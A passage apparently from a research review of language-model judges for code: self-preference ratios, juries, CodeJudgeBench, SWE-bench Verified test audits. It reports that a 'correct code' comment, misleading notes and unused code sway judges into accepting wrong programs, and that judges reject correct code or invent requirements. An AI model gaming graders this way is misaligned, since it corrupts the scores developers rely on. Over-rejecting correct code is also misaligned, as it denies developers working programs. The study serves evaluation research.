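| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 (0.93–1.15) | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.06 (1.04–1.08) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
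| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

On IFEval the effect is weak. Eleven ratios are above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B are clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 comes from seven wrong acceptances among 32 failed instructions. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 confidence intervals lie wholly above 1. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the team resampled individual verdicts as if they were independent. One faulty program can fail dozens of tests, and a judge that misreads the program will misjudge many of those tests for the same reason.

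GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It made roughly 68,000 verdicts on the 12 models' programs, and in 128 of them, about 0.2%, it wrongly accepted its own failures. Its own programs failed only about 6% of the tests, so accepting 38% of the failures raises its own pass rate by at most 2.3 percentage points. That matters when two leading models are a point or two apart, but it is a much smaller effect than readers might expect from "20 times".

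The absolute rates also show why the ratio is a poor way to rank judges:

| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Accuracy | Own failed tests accepted | Unrelated models' failed tests accepted | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
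| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

Llama 4 Maverick accepts most failed tests, whoever wrote the program. Its ratio could never exceed 1.73, because it can't accept more than 100% of its own failed tests. GPT-5's ratio can be very large because it hardly ever accepts failed tests from unrelated models. Measured as a difference, Maverick's self-preference is 20 points, which is larger than GPT-oss-120B's 17, although Maverick's ratio is far smaller. Qwen 3 235B shows no self-preference, but with an accuracy of 65% and so few wrong acceptances, it must be rejecting many programs that work.

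### Are a strong model's mistakes just harder to see?

GPT-5 fails on harder points than weaker models do, so part of its ratio could reflect the difficulty that Roytburg and colleagues describe. The data partly support this, since about 65% of GPT-5's failed tests belonged to programs on which the 12 judges averaged less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's.

Pombal and colleagues tried to correct for it by grouping programs by how often the judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three groups where average accuracy ran from 50% to 80%. The easiest group where GPT-5 had any failures held a fifth of its failed tests, and it accepted none of those. In a stricter check, they kept only tests that both GPT-5 and one rival had failed. The ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (interval 3.1 to 12.8) and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B (6.5 to 39.0).

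So a fairer figure for GPT-5 is perhaps 5 to 12, with wide uncertainty. Even this may be too high, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one with an obvious crash and the other with a subtle error. Another hint that difficulty plays a part is that GPT-oss-120B accepted GPT-5's failed tests at nine times the rate for unrelated models, but its own at only six times that rate. A preference for its model family would explain some of that, but a preference for only its own answers would not.

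### HealthBench and the missing answer key

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, many of them matters of opinion, such as whether the tone is right. Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as a substitute for ground truth. The judges, one from each family, were GPT-oss-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the largest Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in the study. On HealthBench's own test for judges, the largest models of the five families scored between 0.61 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect, so the majority verdict is far from certain to be right.

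Six judges had ratios clearly above 1, and four, including both Llama models, had ratios clearly below 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.54. It wrongly marked as met 8.3% of the criteria that its own answers failed, compared with 5.4% for unrelated models' answers. After subtracting each judge's general leniency, the team found that GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many.

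A majority vote that includes the judge or another model from its family tends to hide the judge's bias. When the team rebuilt the reference without the judge's family, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. But the method could also overstate the bias. GPT-5 wrote the best answers by the panel's scoring, and if it correctly marks a criterion as met when three of the five panel judges do not, the method counts that as overrating. On LiveCodeBench, the tests rule out this error.

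Self-preference was also slightly stronger on negative criteria, which describe a fault and deduct points if met. On these criteria, the odds of overrating rose by a further 8% when the answer was the judge's own. For conversations in HealthBench's emergency referral category, the odds roughly doubled.

### Pairwise, pointwise and rubric judging

On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues also compared the forms of judging, using the nine judges with downloadable weights. For each form, they measured how often a judge rated an output equal to or better than one that met more instructions. They ran pairwise comparisons in both orders to limit the position effect, and for pointwise scoring they asked the judge for the fraction of instructions met.

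Self-preference was much more severe in pairwise comparison than in pointwise scoring or rubric judging, which showed roughly equal amounts. The team suggests that a judge recognises its own output more easily when another model's output is beside it. This fits what Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024, when all their models were worse at identifying their own summaries when shown one summary at a time. Asking about one criterion per request produced slightly more self-preference than presenting the whole list.

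Judges using rubrics rarely scored their own worse output above a better one. On IFEval, between 88% and 98% of a judge's errors in its own favour rated the two outputs as equal. In a benchmark, such ties narrow the gap between two models but seldom change which is ahead.

More reasoning does not seem to reduce self-preference reliably. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length first, but Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent once they applied their control. In the Pombal study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at high reasoning effort, while its ratio went from 0.98 to 1.63. These findings could all be true if reasoning reduces a judge's mistakes on every model's outputs, but least on its own.

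### Recognition, familiarity and labels

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that a judge favours its own work, even when nobody tells it which answer is its own, because it recognises its own writing. Without extra training, GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after training on 500 examples. Across the trained versions, self-preference rose linearly with the ability to recognise their own summaries. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same linear relationship.

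Wataoka and colleagues suggested, more simply, that judges prefer text they can easily predict, which usually includes their own. The standard measure of predictability is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to each successive word. Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. When the perplexity was similar, they treated their own answers and other models' answers alike. GPT-4, the most biased judge in the study, had to be left out of this analysis because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities.

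*Who Judges Matters* extends this to model families. No judge in that study graded its own answers, but each graded those of a relative, another model from the same family. The study compared different judges on the same family's answers, because comparing one judge's support for different families would mostly reflect which family writes better. Yi judges, for example, gave Yi answers 49.7% of the available support, while other judges gave them 42.1%. All four families in the study received more support from their own judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from a relative was also about twice as predictable per token, and accounting for this removed 61% of the statistical effect.

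The Pombal results support recognition as an explanation. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge identified as its own when asked and 0.72 for its own programs that it didn't identify. The ratio was still 1.48 among the outputs that judges found most predictable, so familiarity can't fully explain self-preference. Length mattered more, with the ratio rising from 0.90 for a judge's shortest programs to 5.32 for its longest. Long programs are harder to check, which again suggests that difficulty accounts for part of the effect.

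If recognition or familiarity causes self-preference, the bias should disappear when the judge sees no text of its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, such as an event or a setting, and the judges rated the selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

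Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher marks on average, but the other judges also tended to rate those selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. The remaining preference was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. This is good evidence that much of the bias comes from style, though rating a list of story elements is very different from checking a program.

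They then added authorship labels to the prompt. Judges gave the same selection about 4.9 points when the prompt called it "your own selection" and 4.5 when the prompt attributed it to "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges favored selections labeled as their own. Panickssery and colleagues had seen something similar on one of their two news datasets, where swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Leaving authorship out of the prompt easily avoids this part of the bias.

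Chen, Wang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having a third model rewrite both answers in a common style before judging. The bias of Llama 3.1 8B, in the version without chat training, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This is a reasonable option for chat answers, but rewriting code could introduce bugs or fix the ones the judge is supposed to find.

### Committees of judges from different families

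A more common remedy is to have several judges vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a panel of three small models from three companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo. The gap between its scores and human scores also varied less across the models being judged, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points on one dataset, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. Part of the panel's lead over GPT-4 was due to the prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725.

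Pombal and colleagues tested a committee of five judges: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 235B. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 when GPT-5 judged alone to 4.18 (interval 3.64 to 4.69) under the committee's majority vote. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs, it fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, where bias was already small, none of the changes was statistically clear.

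GPT-5's preference for itself probably doesn't explain most of the remaining 4.18. The committee of five accepts a failed test only if at least three judges do, so at least two judges other than GPT-5 must have made the same mistake. For Gemma 3 27B's and Llama 4 Maverick's programs, the committee's ratio was below 0.5, so it caught their failures more easily than those of unrelated models. One would expect this pattern if GPT-5's bugs are harder to find. GPT-5's own ratio is about five times the committee's, close to the 5.5 from the tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed.

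A committee can therefore outvote one member's bias toward its own answers, but it can't remove errors that the members share. On LiveCodeBench tests that all 12 models had failed, the five judges' verdicts agreed more often than chance would predict. Since the right verdict on these tests is always "fail", the extra agreement comes from shared mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang found the same problem on pairs of chat answers, where even juries of different models gained less than independent voters would.

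It is less clear how to choose the committee's members. Pombal and colleagues conclude that the judges' accuracy matters most and the variety of model families matters less. But their regression, over 2,497 possible committees, predicts the average ratio of the individual members instead of the ratio of their joint vote, so it is weak evidence about which committees work. In that regression, higher member accuracy is also associated with higher ratios. The choice of members does affect results. In *Who Judges Matters*, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across all four families.

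On IFEval, self-preference fell when the team dropped the criteria on which the judges in a committee disagreed most. But this makes the benchmark easier, because judges tend to disagree on the difficult cases. Where tests exist, a developer could run them on those cases instead.

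## Contest programs judged by reading them

A model judge can grade a program without running it, by reading the task and the code and predicting whether the program would pass its tests.

### Why reading is a weak guide to behaviour

A wrong character that breaks a program can be hard to spot by reading. This Python function counts the prime numbers up to a limit:

```python
from math import isqrt

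def count_primes(limit):
    count = 0
    for n in range(2, limit + 1):
        if all(n % d for d in range(2, isqrt(n) + 1)):
            count += 1
    return count
```

For each n, the function tries every divisor d from 2 up to the square root of n, and counts n if none of them divides it. With a limit of 300 it returns 62, which is correct. Changing `isqrt(n) + 1` to `isqrt(n) + 2` makes it try one more divisor. The extra divisor is unnecessary but harmless for larger n, but for n = 2 it is 2 itself, so the function stops counting 2 as a prime and returns 61. To find the bug by reading, someone has to think of n = 2 and work through the line with that value. Running the function with a limit of 2 exposes the bug at once, because it returns 0 instead of 1.

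A judge that reasons at length can write out such a trace, but it may trace the wrong value or make a mistake partway through. The problem is worse when the output is visual. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs that build 3D objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's verdicts on 64.7% of pairs when given the rendered objects and on 51.7% when given only the code.

Another way to grade code without running it is to ask how probable a model finds it. The grader gives a model the task and the program and averages the log-probability of each token (a word fragment or symbol):

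score = (1/T) · Σ log p(token t | task, earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens. A wrong character in a familiar line is usually improbable, so it lowers the score. On HumanEval-X, a set of short problems in several programming languages, this score consistently separated correct solutions from copies with one small change, while model judges failed to do so. The judges, especially the larger ones, did better on programs that models had written. A model's mistake is often fluent code that does the wrong thing, and such code may have a high probability.

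### How CodeJudgeBench works

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of responses to contest problems, with one right and one wrong response in each pair. The problems come from LiveCodeBench and date from May 2023 to April 2025. There are three tasks:

- Writing code (2,103 pairs). A model wrote several programs for each problem. The team paired one that passed all of LiveCodeBench's tests with one that failed at least one of them.
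- Repairing code (2,409 pairs). The judge also sees a faulty program and its error message, and chooses between two attempted repairs. The same tests supply the labels.
- Predicting test outputs (840 pairs). A model predicted what a correct program would output for a given input, and the known output shows whether it was right. The judge chooses between two such predictions, for different inputs.

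The labels for the first two tasks are only as accurate as the tests. Most judges are prompted to write their own solution first and then choose between the two responses, with no ties. Each pair appears in both orders and the results are averaged, so guessing scores 50%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge, with these accuracies:

| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard | All pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
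| Writing code | 98.9% | 90.0% | 62.2% | 82.0% |
| Repairing code | 99.3% | 93.4% | 67.8% | 84.9% |
| Predicting test outputs | 97.8% | 89.8% | 69.2% | 79.5% |

Predicting outputs has the highest score on hard pairs but the lowest overall score, because 59% of its pairs are hard, compared with about 40% for the other two tasks.

### What "hard" means

Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of the strongest judges got a pair right, so the low scores on the hard pairs follow partly from the definition. The scores are therefore only limited evidence that even the best judge is not far above chance on difficult code.

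Suppose five judges judge every pair by tossing a coin, and a pair counts as hard if at most two of them get it right. Their average accuracy would be 31% on the hard pairs and 69% on the others, even though no pair was harder than another. The overall figures aren't affected by this way of sorting pairs.

Selection can't fully explain the low scores on the hard pairs, though. A judge that had no part in setting the difficulty levels and guessed at random would score 50% on them. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite almost certainly didn't help set the levels, since its average accuracy was only 53%, yet it scored 43% on the hard pairs for writing code. Both weak and strong judges evidently rate some wrong programs above the right ones.

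### Order, author and scoring method

As with chat answers, the order of the responses affected accuracy, which differed by up to 14 percentage points, depending on the judge, between runs with the right response first and runs with it second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned towards the second response on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with the right response first when judging new programs, and with it second when judging repairs. Order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro least.

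Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the code. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was right on 90% of pairs, but on pairs of its own programs it was right on only 73%. The same model wrote both programs in each pair, so a simple preference for its own work can't explain this. Problem difficulty is a more likely cause of most of the gap than coding style, which Jiang and colleagues suggest influences the judges. Each model's set contains only problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so a stronger model's set has harder problems. All 12 judges in this comparison did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs. Style may still explain why some judges did unusually well on one model's code relative to other judges.

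The gap grows when a judge must choose among several candidates. The team had each author model write five programs per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs and in 42% with its own.

Pointwise scoring did worse than pairwise comparison. When ten judges scored each program on its own from one to five, they gave the right and wrong programs in a pair the same score about half the time on average. QwQ-32B scored the right program higher in 46% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7%, and tied on the rest. Breaking its ties at random would give an accuracy of 69%, against 77% when it compared the two programs directly.

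Some of these ties come from the scale, because two programs that both look correct both get a five. Pairwise comparison avoids this because exactly one program in each test pair is guaranteed to be right, but a developer checking whether a single program works has no such guarantee.

### Edits that leave behaviour unchanged

If a judge is predicting what a program does, changes that the computer ignores shouldn't affect the verdict. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human submissions to beginner contests. The researchers took 200 problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong program per problem, and removed all comments. Judges then graded the programs one at a time, before and after a cosmetic edit.

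One of their examples is a faulty program for counting primes. In the function above, the same bug and edit would look like this:

```python
# Written by an expert developer
if all(n % d for d in range(1, isqrt(n) + 1)):
```

The divisors now start at 1, which divides every number, so the function never counts a prime. In the example by Moon and colleagues, the judge rejected the faulty program but accepted it after they added a comment crediting it to an expert.

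The table gives their results for Python. The "correct" columns show sensitivity (correct programs accepted) and the "wrong" columns specificity (wrong programs rejected).

| Edit | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: wrong | Llama 3.1 70B: correct | Llama 3.1 70B: wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 49.0% | 83.5% |
| Comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 83.3% | 58.1% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6% | 60.8% | 46.2% | 83.5% |
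| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% | 49.5% | 84.9% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 24.5% | 93.0% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% | 50.0% | 81.9% |
| One unused function added | 77.7% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 82.8% |

Comments crediting an expert had little effect on average, despite the example. The plain claim "correct code" and the comments describing the wrong task had much larger effects.

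For GPT-4o, the edits mainly changed how lenient the judge was. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.48 without an edit and between 0.43 and 0.51 with one, so it distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones about as well as before. The "correct code" comment improved Llama's J from 0.33 to 0.41, because Llama had been rejecting half of the correct programs. A model that learns to add such a comment would still raise its score without writing better code.

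Comments that describe the wrong task are a less clear case. A human reviewer might reasonably object to them, although the judges were asked only to decide whether the code did the task.

Adding more unused code had a clearer effect than adding one unused function. With eight unused functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of correct Python programs, up from 80%, but rejected 47% of wrong ones, down from 64%. When the same judge was asked to write test cases before giving its verdict, the edits had a smaller effect on average, but its accuracy on unedited programs fell from 72% to 67%.

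All of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and none is a reasoning model. However, the ACL version of *CodeJudgeBench*, published in July 2026, added tests with changed variable names and misleading comments, and found that all its judges, including the reasoning models, were sensitive to both changes.

### Cues in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues left the response pairs from CodeJudgeBench unchanged but added a note about them to the prompt. In one version, for example, the note described the first response as a refined revision and the second as an unrefined draft. The notes had nothing to do with which response was right. The researchers placed the right response first in one run and second in the other.

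The table shows the accuracy of two small judges on the code-writing pairs:

| Note about the first response | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, right one first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, right one second | Qwen3-4B, right one first | Qwen3-4B, right one second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% |
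| Longer and more detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 80.2% |

A note that favoured the first response raised accuracy when that response was right and lowered accuracy when it was wrong. The note about length instead pushed both judges towards the second response. Averaged over both positions of the correct response, accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and between 69% and 72% for Qwen3-4B. The Qwen3-4B figures cover only the code-writing cases in which it gave a verdict in the required format, about 49% of the total.

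Testing only one position could make such a cue look like a better prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested a GPT model, whose version they don't specify, but report only its runs with the right response first. Its accuracy on code-writing pairs rose from 80% to 89% with the "refined" note and fell to 70% with the note about length. On predicted test outputs, a note about rich formatting and trivia cut its accuracy from 77% to 61%. These changes show that the judge was sensitive to the notes, but the increases are not evidence of better judging.

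Cues can also make a judge look more reliable. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice on 59% of the code-writing pairs. With the note about a confident tone, it did so on 86%, because it nearly always chose the first response.

### Correct code rejected

Judges can also be too strict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python programs, each in a correct and a buggy version, and asked whether the code met the requirement. With one prompt they requested only a yes or no, with a second they also requested an explanation, and with a third they requested an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

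On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs with the first prompt, 59% with the second and 73% with the third. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct programs rose less, from 26% to 36%. Asking for an explanation did not make every model stricter. Mistral Small rejected slightly fewer correct HumanEval programs with the second prompt than with the first.

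In 48% of these rejections the judge claimed a flaw in the logic, often without giving an input that would show it, and in 14% it added a requirement that wasn't in the task. Complaints about style were rare. Asking a model for a fix may suggest to it that something is broken.

Jin and Chen try to catch mistaken rejections by running the proposed fix. Their filter overturns a rejection if only the original program passes the tests, or if both the original and the fix pass and behave the same on further inputs. On HumanEval, the filter cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 55% to 16%. But it needs tests, and a developer who has good tests can use them to grade the original program directly.

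*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) replicated the original study with the same prompts on six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked for an explanation and a fix, these models rejected 20% of the supposedly correct programs under the original scoring, compared with an average of 61% in the original study.

Many of those 20% came from wrong labels rather than mistakes by the judges. Farrag found that the code for checking MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks, defined its tests but never ran them. MBPP's 533 pairs also covered only 91 distinct requirements, so one wrong label could count several times. After an audit of the labels, counterexamples exposed defects in another 79 programs. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when asked for an explanation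 and a fix. They accepted about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt.

These rates may slightly overstate the judges' accuracy. Farrag searched for those further defects in programs that a judge had rejected, so a program with a defect that every judge missed could still count as correct. The benchmarks are also public and several years old, so current models have probably seen many of the solutions in training.

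Even a low rate of false rejection matters when most programs are correct. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, models given the explain-and-fix prompt would reject nearly all 10 and about five of the 90 correct ones, so roughly a third of their rejections would be mistaken. The developer also gets proposed fixes, and when the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their fixes passed the task's tests.

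Models may again reject correct code at high rates when the code is less familiar. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs written in Verilog. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, depending on the model, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

### The case for judging by reading

The main argument for grading code by reading it is that this still works when the code can't be run or tested. A fragment may depend on a private database, a particular device or a library that isn't installed, and a new request usually comes without tests.

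Judges have also improved quickly. On CodeJudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason at length before answering, averaged 59% across the three tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82%. Reasoning mattered more than size, as Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, averaged 66%, while a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained specifically as a judge averaged 56%.

Newer judges are good enough to help choose among candidate programs. In *JURIST* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared programs that DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had written for LiveCodeBench problems, and the programs it chose were correct for 86.3% of the problems. The paper's own judge, also called JURIST, reached 84.7% with only 1.7 billion parameters. An older grading model, Skywork-o1 PRM 7B, reached 68.7% when choosing among DeepSeek's programs. These percentages also depend on how often DeepSeek wrote a correct program.

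A judge can also assess qualities that tests don't measure, such as whether code is readable or helpful. *DevBench* (2026), a code-completion benchmark (not the DevBench that Shi and colleagues used), uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to score completions for relevance and helpfulness. Gemini's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average human score on 450 completions, but differed greatly from it on 11% of them.

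It is harder for a model to pick which of two pieces of code developers prefer. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with developers' preferences on 58% of code completions, 53% of requested edits and 66% of coding chats. When a choice counted only if it stayed the same after the two pieces of code were swapped, agreement fell to 47%, 37% and 52%.

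Model judges still fall short of people at rating readability. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ratings of code readability, code summaries and commit messages (developers' notes on their changes). They measured how well each judge agreed with the typical human rating, and compared that with how well a single human rater left out of the panel did. The best judge from each original study scored below the human rater overall, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not do consistently better.

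The human ratings were a weak standard. Nine students rated the readability of 124 Java snippets, and their agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so little agreement, it is hard to tell which of a judge's readability scores are wrong.

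## Bug fixes graded by running tests: SWE-bench Verified

Most established software projects include a suite of tests, which are short programs that run the project's code and check the results. If a language model proposes a bug fix, the tests can grade it without anyone reading the code. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from the history of open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

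### How a test suite grades a fix

Each task begins with an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a feature, and with the change that a developer made to resolve it. That change is the reference fix, and the tests that came with it grade the model's attempt. In this invented example, a function averages a sensor's readings and skips the missing ones:

```python
def average(readings):
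    values = [r for r in readings if r is not None]
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The issue reads: "`average` crashes with a ZeroDivisionError when a sensor has no valid readings. It should raise a ValueError with a clear message." The developer who fixed it added the first of these tests, and the project already had the second:

```python
def test_no_readings():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="no valid readings"):
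        average([])

def test_skips_missing():
    assert average([2, None, 4]) == 3
```

Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, describe the grading procedure for a newer benchmark that follows SWE-bench's design:

1. The builders take a snapshot of the project's code from just before the fix. They put it in a container, an isolated environment with the right language version and libraries.
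2. They run the tests on the snapshot, apply the reference fix and run them again. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second show whether a patch resolves the issue. Tests that pass both times show whether it breaks anything else.
3. The model receives the issue and the snapshot, but not the tests, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.
4. The grader applies the patch in a fresh container, discards any changes the model made to the test files, and adds the hidden tests.
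5. The grader runs the tests. The patch counts as correct only if every test in both groups passes.

In the example, `test_no_readings` must go from failing to passing, and `test_skips_missing` must keep passing.

### A wrong fix that passes and a correct fix that fails

Suppose one model submits fix A:

```python
def average(readings):
    if not readings:
        raise ValueError("no valid readings")
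    values = [r for r in readings if r is not None]
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

Fix A is wrong but passes both tests because neither includes a list in which every reading is missing. For such a list, as in `average([None, None])`, the function still divides by zero because the list isn't empty when the function checks it.

Another model submits fix B:

```python
def average(readings):
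    values = [r for r in readings if r is not None]
    if not values:
        raise ValueError("nothing to average")
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

Fix B handles both cases because it checks the list after removing the missing readings. But it fails `test_no_readings`, which requires the words "no valid readings", even though the issue asked only for a clear message.

Adding tests reduces only the first kind of error and can make the second worse. A new test for `average([None, None])` would catch fix A, but if it required the same wording, fix B would fail a second test.

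### From HumanEval to SWE-bench

The practice of grading models by running their code became standard with HumanEval, the set of short problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The paper behind it, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reports results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, the team generated n programs per problem, usually 200, and counted the number c that passed:

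pass@k = average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k programs in which none passes. If three of ten programs pass and k = 2, the result is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 51%, and on average it underestimates the true value.

A high pass@k is useful only if somebody can tell which of the k programs works. A version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability solved only 44.5%. Most of the gain from repeated attempts therefore depended on having the tests.

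HumanEval averages fewer than ten tests per problem, which proved too few. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764 with a tool called EvalPlus. ChatGPT wrote an initial set of difficult inputs, and a program then varied them, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus ran each generated program on these inputs and compared its output with that of the reference solution.

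In one problem, a function must return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. It passed HumanEval's tests but failed one of the new ones. Across 26 models, pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it. Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions, which supply the expected outputs.

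SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses tasks from whole projects rather than single functions. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) reports that the benchmark's builders collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 Python projects. Filtering and test runs reduced these to 2,294 tasks. Some of the tests were too specific and some of the issues too vague, so OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. The 500 tasks kept after this review became SWE-bench Verified.

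### Audits of fixes that passed

Human review did not remove all the weak tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write more tests. They ran these on the reference fix and on the patches submitted by coding agents, which are models with tools for searching, editing and running a project's code. When a patch and the reference fix behaved differently, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

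They found insufficient tests for 26 of the 500 tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of the patches (15.7%) were wrong. They also audited SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. One of its tasks was to make the curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing data. The original test removed values from both x and y, so it missed an error in one agent's patch that occurred when only x had missing values.

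The script that reads the test results can also have bugs. On one task from Django, a framework for building websites, it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. A corrected script exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified. The added tests exposed 92, which brought the total to 169, counting patches found both ways once.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) was a later and larger audit. It collected the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best submissions on the public leaderboard, then strengthened the tests. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that was related to the fix but that the existing tests didn't run. It then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that still passed, and added tests to catch them.

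The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell to fifth. The second stage mattered because a test can run a line of code without detecting a wrong result. Tests from the first stage alone lowered the average score by 11.3 percentage points, and both stages together lowered it by 14.6.

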